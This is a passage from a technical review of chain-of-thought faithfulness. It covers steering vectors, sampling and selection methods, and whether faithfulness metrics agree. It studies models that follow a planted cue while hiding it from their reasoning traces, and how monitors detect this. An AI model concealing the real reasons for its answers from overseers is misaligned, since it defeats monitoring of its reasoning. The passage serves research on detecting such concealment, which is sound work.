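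The source of a vector also mattered little. When Nguyen and colleagues moved vectors between datasets, the effect correlated at 0.97 with that of the new dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset. For transfers between cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The high correlations arose partly because both vectors were tested on the same questions. With separate halves of the questions, they fell to 0.75 and 0.41, though the researchers attribute most of the remaining shortfall to noise in small samples. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on BBH and MMLU had no effect on those datasets but raised acknowledgement on GPQA.

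This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one cue's wording, although it doesn't show whether the effect transfers to other metrics. It also makes it harder to tell what the vectors represent. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from real traces and from templates pointed in similar directions (a cosine of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction), so templated text that reflects no decision was enough to produce much of the same vector. The optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to both, yet had similar effects. Tripling the steering strength from 2.5 to 7.5 hardly changed the gain on any dataset.

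Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Nguyen and colleagues did not include this control. Li and colleagues included a similar one in their study of code analysis. Holding activations constant along the direction a probe had found changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while using each of five random directions instead changed it in 5 to 11. Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU result, in which 29% of all traces gained an acknowledgement and only 3% lost one. It could explain more of their GPQA result, in which 22% gained one and 16% lost one.

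The comparison between datasets is also uncertain. The researchers steered at whichever layer had the most accurate probe for each dataset and cue, which was layer 10 for MMLU, 15 for GPQA and 3 for BBH with the professor cue. The large effect on MMLU could be due to the layer as much as the questions. They chose the layers using the test questions, so the test data were not entirely new.

### Disclosure without more cue use

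Nguyen and colleagues consider two ways steering could make a model acknowledge a cue more often without making its reasoning more faithful. Steering might make the cue more salient, so that the model relies on it more, or it might make the model mention a cue that did not affect its answer.

Their evidence against the first is strong. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B chose the cued option 32% of the time without steering and 35% with it. Hidden cue use, the share of these traces that did not acknowledge the cue, fell from 31% to 5%. Across the four cues on GPQA, cue use fell from 71% to 70% and hidden cue use from 48% to 42%. By contrast, Mehta's disclosure prompt nearly doubled how often models chose the cued answer. However, steering lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7 points, more than the 3-point rise in cue use can explain, so it may have had some other harmful effect.

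If models choose an answer before they write their reasoning, that would explain why steering leaves cue use unchanged. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives evidence that instruction-tuned models often do this. Nguyen and colleagues add the vector only while the model is generating text, when it may already have chosen an answer. Steering would then change the model's explanation but not its answer. A disclosure fix should have this effect, but a vector that simply added mentions of the cue would have it too.

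### Traces that did not follow the cue

The unfollowed-cue control can show whether steering just adds mentions. Nguyen and colleagues do not report acknowledgement separately for traces that did not choose the cued option, but it follows from the rates they do report. If $U$ is the rate of cue use, $A$ the overall acknowledgement rate and $H$ the rate of hidden cue use, the acknowledgement rate among the remaining traces is

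$$\frac{A - U(1-H)}{1-U}$$

On MMLU without steering, this is (0.62 − 0.32 × 0.69) / 0.68, or about 0.59. With steering, it is (0.89 − 0.35 × 0.95) / 0.65, or about 0.86. The last two rows of this table are not in their paper and are calculated from rounded figures.

| Gemma-3 12B, professor cue | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | GPQA, unsteered | GPQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cued option | 32% | 35% | 66% | 62% |
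| Acknowledged the cue, when they chose it | 69% | 95% | 61% | 63% |
| Acknowledged the cue, when they did not | about 59% | about 86% | about 43% | about 60% |
| Discrimination | about 10 points | about 9 points | about 18 points | about 3 points |

On MMLU, acknowledgement rose by about the same amount whether or not the model followed the cue, and discrimination stayed near 10 points. On GPQA, almost all of the gain came from traces in which the model did not follow the cue. Nguyen and colleagues note that the GPQA pattern may reflect the model mentioning the cue without relying on it.

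The rounding could shift the MMLU discrimination figures by up to 2 points and the GPQA ones by about 3. Sampling error is a bigger problem, since a rough 95% interval for the change in discrimination on MMLU runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 17. A moderate improvement is therefore still possible. As in Mehta's experiment, the model may also choose the cued option for reasons other than the cue. Gemma-3 12B got 19% of MMLU questions wrong without any cue. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would account for about 6 of the 32 percentage points of apparent cue use. On GPQA, where it got 66% wrong without a cue, the same calculation gives 22 of 66 points, so a third of the apparent cue use there may be incidental.

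For someone monitoring the MMLU traces, steering made the absence of a mention better evidence that the model had not followed the cue, but it did not make a mention more informative. Among traces that mentioned the cue, the model had followed it in 36% without steering and 37% with steering. Among traces that did not mention it, that share fell from 26% to 16%. This favours steering, but the 16% is only about 3 traces out of 18.

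### A general push or truthful reports

The MMLU figures could mean that the vector pushes the model to mention the cue, whatever role the cue played. They could also mean that the model had noticed the cue all along and steering made it say so, even when it had rejected the cue. In that case, the steered traces would be more faithful than traces that never mention the cue.

Nguyen and colleagues instructed their judge to score awareness of the cue, not whether the model followed it, so the judge could not distinguish these cases.

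Separating the two explanations requires measuring the cue's influence and comparing it with the account in the trace. A researcher could run the steered model many times on each question, with and without the cue, and record how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option. A judge would then sort the traces by whether they contain a claim to have followed the cue, a claim to have rejected it, or only a mention of it. If the reports are truthful, claims to have followed the cue should occur mostly on questions where it had a large effect, and claims to have rejected it mostly where it had little. If steering is a general push towards disclosure, the claims should bear little relation to the size of the effect.

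Two easier controls would help. A researcher could steer the model on questions with no cue to see whether it invents one, as some models did under Mehta's prompt. Nguyen and colleagues scored acknowledgement only on questions that had a cue. A researcher could also add an irrelevant remark, such as "a professor has just moved offices". If steering increased mentions of the remark as much as mentions of the cue, it would be making the model repeat its input.

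Research on introspection already uses controls like these. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted a concept such as "bread" into a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They knew the right answer each time, so they could subtract the false positive rate from the detection rate. This subtraction matters because a base model, without the later training that makes it an assistant, reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. Adding a trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 points for concepts outside the vector's training, without more false positives. This shows that an intervention on activations can improve discrimination, not just increase the number of positive reports.

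Two other studies checked whether injecting a concept makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found almost no shift on questions with obvious answers, or when random noise of the same size replaced the concept. But it found a shift of up to 26 points on questions that the model often got wrong, compared with at most 39 on questions about introspection, and easy control questions alone would not have revealed this.

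### Counting false claims of influence

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* used a version of the unfollowed-cue control for cue tests. A reasoning model might claim that a professor's opinion changed its answer when it would have given that answer anyway, so the paper reports both recall and precision. Recall is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the cue's influence, and precision is the share of all such acknowledgements for which the answer had switched. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 59% is its recall on the cue it acknowledged most often. Its precision on that cue was 63%, so more than a third of its claims of influence were false by this test. On five other cues, precision ranged from 11% to 85%.

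The paper combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which was 61% for R1 on that cue. F1 is less suitable for judging a fix, because more mentions can raise it even if the model gets no better at telling which cues influenced its answer. If every mention on MMLU counted as a claim of influence, steering would raise Gemma-3 12B's F1 from 0.47 to 0.54. But a model that followed 35% of the cues and mentioned all of them would score 0.52.

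### Metrics that read the steered activations

Some metrics compare a model's explanation with its activations instead of planting a cue. This seems closer to the definition of faithfulness, but steering could raise the score by changing the activations the metric uses, even if the explanation doesn't become more accurate.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where this can be checked. It scores explanations that a model gives after it has answered. For example, when asked which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman (the bridge) and then answer Sweden. A second model extracts the bridge from the explanation. The metric then takes the activations for the last token of "Persona" at several fairly early layers, inserts them into another prompt and has the first model describe what they represent. The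 explanation counts as faithful if any of these descriptions contains the extracted bridge.

Bhan and colleagues used these scores to sort explanations into faithful and unfaithful, built a steering vector from the difference, and scored the steered explanations with the same metric. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations were scored as faithful after steering. This recovery rate leaves out any explanations that went from faithful to unfaithful, so it does not show the net gain.

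Building the vector from NeuroFaith scores doesn't seem to have mattered much. The researchers also steered away from hallucination using a vector from earlier work, built without those scores, and 8.5% to 10.0% of unfaithful explanations became faithful. Steering away from deceptiveness in the same way made about 4% faithful. The researchers did not report results for random vectors, which would show how many explanations change status by chance.

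A more serious concern is that steering may change the activations that the metric uses. Some explanations already named the correct bridge but counted as unfaithful because the metric did not detect it in the activations. After steering, between 1% and 5% of these became faithful while still naming the correct bridge. Since the named bridge was the same, either steering altered the activations, or the decoding or the matching of names came out differently by chance. The rates that Bhan and colleagues give for each category imply that such cases make up roughly a tenth of all conversions.

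Other conversions look more like real improvements. When the activations contained the correct bridge but the explanation named something else, steering made 20% to 58% of explanations faithful, mostly by getting the model to name the correct bridge. These cases make up a third to nearly half of conversions. In the remaining cases, the explanation named a wrong bridge before and after steering, and the published rates do not show whether the explanation or the activations changed.

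A simple precaution would be to record the activations from the original, unsteered answer and steer only the explanation that follows. The steered explanation would then have to match a fixed record. This is harder with a chain of thought, which the model writes before answering, because steering it can also change the process that produces the answer.

### Degenerate text and a single judge

Nguyen and colleagues' metric is computed from the text, so steering cannot change its score in the same direct way. But steering can change the text in ways unrelated to disclosure. Strong steering can make a model loop or lose coherence, and the share of these degenerate traces rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, it rose by 4 to 5 points, about as much as acknowledgement did for the professor and metadata cues. The largest increase was 8 points, for Qwen-3.5 9B with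 the grading-code cue, where accuracy also fell by 6 points.

The judge scored acknowledgement even in degenerate traces, so a trace stuck repeating the professor's opinion would count as faithful. The researchers had kept only questions on which the unsteered trace was not degenerate, so steering could only leave the share of degenerate traces the same or raise it, and some of the increase in that share may be due to this selection. Recalculating the gain without degenerate traces would show how much they contributed. They are unlikely to account for much of the 26-point rise on MMLU, but could account for a good part of the smaller gains on GPQA.

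One small judge model, GPT-5 nano, produced all the labels, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check them against human readers or a second judge. Its criteria were broad, and for the professor cue it looked for any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford. The same judge also chose the traces for the main vectors, so those vectors could have been tuned to what it labels an acknowledgement. The synthetic vectors needed no judge labels and did about as well, which makes this less likely. But the judge still scored every result, and its error rates may differ between steered and unsteered traces.

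## Sampling and decoding methods

At each step of generating text, a model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and the decoding method uses the logits to pick one token. The evidence on whether decoding methods make traces more faithful is thinner than for prompting and steering. Most of it comes from studies designed to improve accuracy or to criticise a metric.

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. Sampling picks at random, and the temperature $T$ controls how much the logits matter. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

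$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different traces and answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that uses this variation by sampling several traces and returning the most common answer.

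Voting makes it less clear what a faithful trace would be. Suppose a system samples five traces for the frying-pan question, three ending in D and two in B. The system returns D because it has the most votes, but the vote count appears in none of the traces. If the system shows the user one of the D traces, that trace can at best explain how that one sample reached D.

### More attempts

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether models that leave out a cue would mention it if they had more attempts. They put each cued question to a model 128 times and kept the $n$ samples in which it chose the cued option. If $c$ of these acknowledged the cue, then

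$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ traces picked from the $n$ all leave out the cue. The score is therefore the probability that at least one of $k$ traces mentions it, averaged over questions. If every trace has the same independent probability $p$ of mentioning the cue, the score is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.10$, the score is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.81 for sixteen, although each trace is still just as likely to leave out the cue.

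With a professor cue, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, averaged over three datasets, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference when the cue was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested answer.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces that don't mention the cue are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They argue that if a trace is incomplete, the cue should appear in another sample, whereas an unfaithful model would omit it every time. They attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment increased the number of attempts, not the length of the traces.

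They also consider the objection that faithful@k just picks out the occasional lucky trace. They reply that chance would not produce a steady rise and would produce similar growth for every cue, perhaps from different starting rates.

But chance can produce both patterns. An extra attempt can add a mention but never remove one, so faithful@k cannot fall as $k$ increases. Different starting rates can also produce very different curves. The predictions below, which are not from the paper, were calculated by applying $1-(1-p)^{16}$ to the acknowledgement rate $p$ on each dataset under greedy decoding, then averaging the results.

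| Model and cue | Acknowledgement rate, greedy decoding | Predicted faithful@16 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it, professor | 17–20% | 0.96 | Close to 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, professor | 1–8% | 0.41 | Below 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 0–6% | 0.29 | Below 0.5 |
| gemma-3-4b-it, metadata | Under 1% | 0.10 | Little change |
| gemma-3-4b-it, black squares | 0–2% | 0.07 | Little change |

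Chance fits these results reasonably well, though acknowledgement rates may differ between greedy decoding and sampling. Chance also fits the results for Qwen-3-32B, which acknowledged the metadata cue about 5% of the time and improved with more attempts. It fits Llama-3.3-70B less well, because that model acknowledged the metadata cue 3% of the time on StrategyQA, which would predict a score of about 0.40 at $k = 16$, but the reported changes were limited.

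Acknowledgements may have clustered in a few questions. Suppose 10% of all traces mention the cue. If every question has a 10% rate, faithful@16 is 0.81. If the model always mentions the cue on one question in ten and never on the rest, faithful@16 stays at 0.10. The curve therefore shows how evenly acknowledgements are spread across questions, not whether the traces that omit the cue describe the model's reasons. The mediation analysis in the same paper is more relevant to whether they do, because it examines those traces directly.

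Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. The judge model wrongly accepted about 11% of the traces that human readers had rejected. If such errors were independent, a model that never acknowledged a cue would score about 0.84 at $k = 16$. The error rate must have been much lower for gemma-3-4b-it with the metadata cue, where the judge accepted under 1% of traces. Some of the difference between cues could therefore come from the judge's errors.

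Reading more traces could still help a monitor. Suppose 10% of traces mention a cue when there is one, and 2% report one when there is none. Discrimination, the gap between these rates, is 8 points with a single trace. With sixteen traces, the chance that at least one mentions a cue is 81% when there is one and 28% when there is none, a gap of 53 points. With 64 traces the gap falls to 27 points, because the monitor already catches nearly every real cue and false alarms keep accumulating. These changes come from the amount of text read, so a fair test of a fix needs the same $k$ with and without the fix. A small $k$ is also more informative, since doubling the acknowledgement rate from 20% to 40% would raise faithful@16 only from 0.97 to almost 1.

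Averaging over all the traces avoids this problem, because the expected average does not depend on how many there are. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports averages for four models on 100 school mathematics problems, with 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem. A trace counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning. The average changed by about 0.10 or less for three of the models, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it went from 0.27 with one sample to 0.89 with five and 0.66 with 20.

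Claude's results with five samples seem more likely to reflect a data-collection problem than the overthinking Mehta suggests, in which generating several traces made Claude second-guess correct answers. The samples are separate, so one cannot influence another. Claude's reported accuracy was 74.3%, which is impossible for exactly 100 problems, so some were probably missing. A missing or unreadable direct answer might also have counted as different from the trace's answer, and therefore as faithful.

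### Selecting traces

A system can also favour traces that score well on a measure related to faithfulness. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, do this with QUIRE, which finds the statements in the question that most influenced a draft answer and adds them to the prompt as hints. It then samples new traces and weights each one's vote by its information gain, which measures how much easier the trace is to predict when the model can see the question. A high value suggests that the trace is based on the question rather than on invented facts.

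Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing each trace with a reference solution. If $b_i$ is the similarity between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their score is

$$\text{FBS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\eta_i\, b_i + (1-\eta_i)(1-b_i)\right]$$

This measure gives credit when a correct answer has good reasoning or a wrong answer has bad reasoning. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.0 with an ordinary trace, 83.6 with plain majority voting and 89.2 with QUIRE.

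Plain voting raised the faithfulness score by 5.6 points, although it does not select for faithful traces. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 93.2%, while average similarity rose only from 86.1 to 87.5. If similarity were the same for correct and wrong answers, the higher accuracy alone would add about 4.6 points. Weighting votes by information gain, without the added hints, scored 1.0 point higher than plain voting on ProntoQA and 0.8 points lower on another logic dataset. QUIRE's larger gain on ProntoQA also required the hints, which change the prompt.

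A newer method keeps each trace with its own answer. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut a trace at several points and have the model write alternative continuations containing deliberate errors. They score the trace's faithfulness by how often the model prefers the original continuation. They then multiply this score by the model's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer, and return the trace with the highest product. On 500 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 78.7% with an ordinary trace and 86.6% with the full method.

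The reported gains are in accuracy, and Sun and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean sound reasoning from one step to the next. In one example, their method gave a correct solution a score of only 0.596, and they criticise the solution for bringing in an unnecessary rule about zero exponents. The model may have considered that rule, in which case mentioning it was faithful.

Even when the trace and answer come from the same run, selecting traces that disclose a cue can change which answer the user gets, because those traces may also be more likely to follow the cue. Suppose a model produces sixteen traces for the frying-pan question. Eight end in D, the professor's answer, and one of those gives the professor's opinion as its reason. A system that favours disclosure will return that trace and its answer. The trace may accurately describe its own run, but the system now returns the professor's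 answer every time instead of half the time. If a system takes the answer from one run and the trace from another, the trace does not describe how the model produced that answer, even if both runs ended in D.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for how much a score rises when researchers count only traces with correct answers. Let $A$ be 1 if a trace passes the faithfulness test and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the researchers keep it. The average among the kept traces exceeds the average among all traces by

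$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The same algebra applies to any rule for choosing which traces to keep. In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 arithmetic problems. The researchers then changed a value in each problem and checked whether the model gave the new correct answer. It did so for 50.7% of all problems, but for 58.1% of those it had originally solved. Counting only the originally solved problems would raise the score by 7.4 points without changing the model.

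The model's ability probably explains part of this gap, because it solved each edited problem from scratch. The problems it originally solved also tended to have fewer operations, and Pan and Pan found that this difference accounted for 43% of the gap. They recommend scoring every trace when possible.

Choosing the highest-scoring trace also favours traces that scored too high by chance. Suppose scores for the same question have a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of their variance is measurement error. The best of four traces will score about 0.10 above average, but its true faithfulness will be only about 0.05 above average. Measuring the selected trace again, independently, would reveal this gap. Using a different metric is better still, since the selected trace may have features that raise its score only on the original metric. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric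 Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in training, ranking sampled traces by one metric and keeping the others for evaluation.

Surface features of the text may also explain why a selector works. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose among four answers. On 39 questions where the four included both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it hit the token limit, picked a correct one 35 times. A selector for faithful traces also needs to be compared with a surface-feature baseline, since a longer trace has more places where a cue could be mentioned.

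Selection may be worthwhile if it gives the user a better trace. To find out whether the model itself has become more faithful, however, researchers need to score fresh samples with selection turned off. If the weights, prompt and sampling settings are unchanged, those samples will score the same on average as before.

### Temperature and near-certain answers

When a metric measures how much corrupting a trace lowers an answer's probability, the result depends on temperature as well as on the trace. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and the original answer's logit is 3 higher than the other's before the corruption and 1 higher afterwards. At temperature 1, the original answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, a drop of 0.22. At temperature 0.5, the same change in logits lowers it from 1.00 to 0.88, a drop of 0.12.

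Lowering the temperature can also raise the score. If the corruption makes the original answer's logit 1 lower than the other answer's, the other answer becomes more likely. A lower temperature widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities both before and after the corruption. The table also gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

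| Original answer's lead in logits | Probability drop, $T = 1$ | Probability drop, $T = 0.5$ | KL divergence, $T = 1$ | KL divergence, $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| From 3 to −1 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 2.10 |

Researchers can avoid this by computing probabilities at the same temperature with and without the intervention. Matching the temperature is not enough if the intervention makes the logits more extreme, as training might. They can then also match traces on confidence, or report the change in logits alongside the change in probability.

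*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a related problem with metrics that use KL divergence. One of them measures how much the answer distribution changes when the answer can draw on the prompt only through the trace. A large change is supposed to mean that the model was bypassing its trace. In a model trained to repair code, where many answers were nearly certain, this metric depended strongly on the entropy (uncertainty) of the answer distribution, sometimes rising and sometimes falling as entropy increased. Gradient-based metrics varied much more smoothly with entropy.

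A companion metric blocks the answer's access to the trace instead, so a larger change should mean that the model relies more on its trace. The metric gave Qwen3-8B a lower score than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, although judges had found that Qwen acknowledged the cue's influence more often (89.4% of cases versus 54.3%). Calling this ranking wrong treats acknowledgement as the standard for faithfulness, and the comparison covers only two models. Still, the paper uses gradient-based metrics as its main measures when it evaluates training methods.

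Temperature also affects metrics that only check whether the answer changed. If a model picks one of two answers 90% of the time, two independent samples will disagree 18% of the time, even when the trace is unaltered. At 70%, they will disagree 42% of the time. A test that counts changed answers as faithful would give the less certain model a higher score. Mehta sampled the reasoning at temperature 0.7 and the direct answers at temperature 0, so some of the differences counted as faithful may have been random. Using the same temperature for both would remove the mismatch but not the randomness. Researchers can estimate the randomness by repeating the unaltered condition and counting how often the answers differ.

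## Do independent measures of faithfulness agree?

A fix that raises scores on several faithfulness tests is more convincing than one that raises a single score, but only if the tests are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes. Suppose half of all traces are faithful and two tests each give the right verdict 80% of the time. A trace that passes one test has an 80% chance of being faithful. If the tests make independent errors, a trace that passes both has a 94% chance. If they always make the same errors, or if the second test is no better than a coin toss, passing both leaves the chance at 80%.

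### What agreement would look like

Campbell and Fiske's method compares each metric with the others, and also with traits that should not drive it. If three common metrics all measure faithfulness, their scores should correlate across traces roughly like this:

| | Cue acknowledgement | Filler tokens | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | High | – | – |
| Unlearning | High | High | – |
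| Accuracy | Low | Low, though a model that can answer without its trace fails the test | Low |
| Confidence | Low | Low, though near-certain answers rarely change | Low, for the same reason |
| Length | Low, though a longer trace has more room for a mention | Low | Low, though more steps mean more chances to pass |

The correlations in the bottom three rows need not be zero, because a model might reason both more faithfully and more accurately on some questions. But they should be clearly lower than the correlations between metrics.

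*Faithfulness as Information Flow* comes close to this design. It measures completeness and necessity, each with both KL divergence and gradients. The two necessity scores should therefore agree with each other better than either agrees with the completeness score from the same method. But the necessity scores ranked the paper's two models in opposite orders, although two models are too few for a correlation.

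### The same traces under three tests

Zaman and Srivastava applied several tests to the same traces. They took traces in which the model had switched to the cued answer without mentioning the cue, so that all of them had failed the acknowledgement test. They then scored these traces with filler tokens and with unlearning. These are the results for the professor cue, added up over the datasets:

| Model | Traces that hid the cue | Passed filler tokens | Passed unlearning |
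|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 280 | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 643 | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1,497 | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 165 | 44 of 165 (27%) | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 193 | 17 of 193 (9%) | Not tested |

In both small Llama models, well over half of the eligible traces passed the unlearning test. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace can be relevant to the answer without mentioning the cue, and that no single metric fully captures faithfulness.

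The 84% for Llama-3-8B is based on only 58 of its 643 traces, because many of the others were empty or degenerate. The unlearning test also excludes every trace that changed the model's answer, since it requires the same answer with and without a trace.

That requirement makes it almost impossible for the filler-token and unlearning tests to confirm each other. A trace passes the filler-token test if the model needs it to reach the answer, but such a trace is usually ineligible for the unlearning test. The counts for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with this. Of the 280 traces, 89 passed the filler-token test and 173 were eligible for the unlearning test, a total of 262. A researcher who accepted a pass on either test could call up to 79% of these traces faithful, although hardly any could have passed both.

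The comparison also leaves out the traces that acknowledged the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, 32% of the non-acknowledging traces passed the filler test. If the acknowledging traces passed at the same rate, the two metrics would be unrelated, but if 90% passed, the metrics would agree fairly well. Llama-3.2-3B produced only seven acknowledging traces with this cue, but gemma-3-4b-it produced 324, which is enough to check.

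Some traces may also have passed by accident. In every case, one added sentence had already changed the model's answer, so many of these answers would probably have changed again under almost any disturbance. The unlearning test also gives each trace several chances to pass, one for each step. When Zaman and Srivastava tuned the test for gemma-3-4b-it, they required that unlearning a step leave at least 95% of the answers to other questions unchanged. If each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step trace would pass 23% of the time. The model's actual pass rate was 27%. Unlearning sentences from an unrelated trace would give a proper baseline.

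### Influence that passes through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava also applied their mediation analysis to traces without cue words. With the professor cue, the indirect effect (the part of the cue's effect that passes through the trace) was clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three datasets.

The balance between direct and indirect effects varied by model and type of cue. The direct effect was significantly larger on two datasets for gemma-3-4b-it, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama-3-8B. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata contained the answer, and the indirect effect was larger when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model only has to justify it, whereas the squares are subtle enough for the reasoning to matter. Traces also influenced answers by making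 the other options less likely, except that Qwen-3-32B's traces lowered the probability of the cued option in the metadata condition.

An indirect effect shows that a trace affected the answer, but not that it describes the reasons for the answer. In the frying-pan example, the argument about strength had a real effect, but the trace doesn't explain why the model stopped reasoning about heat. The mediation result is compatible with calling this trace incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava would, or unfaithful, as Barez and colleagues would.

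The indirect effect is also hard to avoid, because a trace written under the cue usually supports the cued option and may name it. Inserting a trace that concludes "steel" will make almost any model more likely to answer steel. Removing the sentences that state an answer, and then swapping the traces, would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

The same paper looks for the cue inside the models using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. Words such as "professor" appeared at contrasts like "however", at the start of numbered steps, and near the word "answer", even though the traces never contained them. This suggests that information about the cue was present while the model wrote. But the cue was still in the prompt, and the researchers examined only positions where such words had appeared. To show that the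 words were related to the model's use of the cue, they would need to run the same search on traces where the model ignored it.

### Agreement as self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most of these tests measure self-consistency. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency, also treats cue tests and trace corruption as forms of it. If this is right, two tests could agree simply because the model is consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank found that some models pass tests that check only whether their outputs are consistent, even though CC-SHAP shows that these models use the input quite differently for the answer and for the explanation.

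*Breaking the Chain* separates consistency from causal dependence by scoring each case twice. The first score, $F_{\text{ID}}$, is the share of cases in which the model's decision follows from its own intermediate step. The second, $F_{\text{Strong}}$, is the share in which this is true both before and after the researchers alter that step. The difference is the share of cases in which the model only appeared to rely on the step:

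$$\Delta = F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{Strong}}$$

Suppose 90% of a model's marks for chemistry answers match its own marking scheme, but only 50% also follow the scheme after someone edits it, a gap of 40 points. Tests that only compared marks with unedited schemes would all have given the model a high score, however many were run.

Other researchers think metrics disagree because faithfulness covers several different properties. Young argues that the three scorers in the cue study measured distinct constructs with the same name, so the gaps between them were not measurement error. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* concludes that metrics based on the trace and metrics based on the model's weights capture separate facets. If they are right, averaging several scores into one would hide which facet had changed. But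 researchers could also use this explanation to excuse a bad metric, by attributing any disagreement to another facet, so it needs evidence that each metric measures its own facet accurately.

### Accuracy, confidence and length

One well-known metric seemed to fail the comparison with accuracy in 2024. Lanham and colleagues had counted how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this with three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter regardless of the question, so their answers match out of habit. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without a trace, and divided by how often the model chose the same letter:

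$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\text{same answer with and without a trace})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling})}$$

Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score but 74% in the corrected one. More accurate models looked less faithful by the corrected score. Bentham and colleagues concluded that this strong correlation casts doubt on the metric's validity.

The correction may have produced much of this correlation. When the answer options are shuffled, a capable model chooses the same option under its new letter, so with four options it repeats the old letter only about a quarter of the time. If its answer is the same with and without a trace in 80% of cases, its corrected score is 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2. A weak model whose answer is also the same in 80% of cases, but which repeats its letter 80% of the time because of a bias toward certain letters, scores 0.80 / 0.80 = 1.0. The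 formula therefore makes the capable model look more than three times as unfaithful, although the traces changed both models' answers equally often. The original score was also flawed, because it counted letter bias as unfaithfulness.

A more recent metric did better on accuracy. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, map which earlier steps of a trace are needed to justify each later one. They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on those justifying steps ($D_2$) and how much it depends on other earlier steps ($D_1$). The unfaithful share is

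$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

In controlled tests, this share responded to hidden dependence as intended. Across mathematical and multi-step reasoning tasks, it had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with correctness, but answers with higher unfaithfulness scores were consistently more uncertain. Models may rely on undisclosed material when they are unsure, but uncertainty also directly changes the probabilities used to calculate the score. An intervention that made a model more confident might therefore lower its unfaithfulness score without changing how well the trace describes the reasoning.

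*Two regimes of unfaithfulness*

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) checked several metrics against human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of 1,303 traces from four models, each labelled faithful or unfaithful. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfaithful trace higher than a random faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5.

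| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
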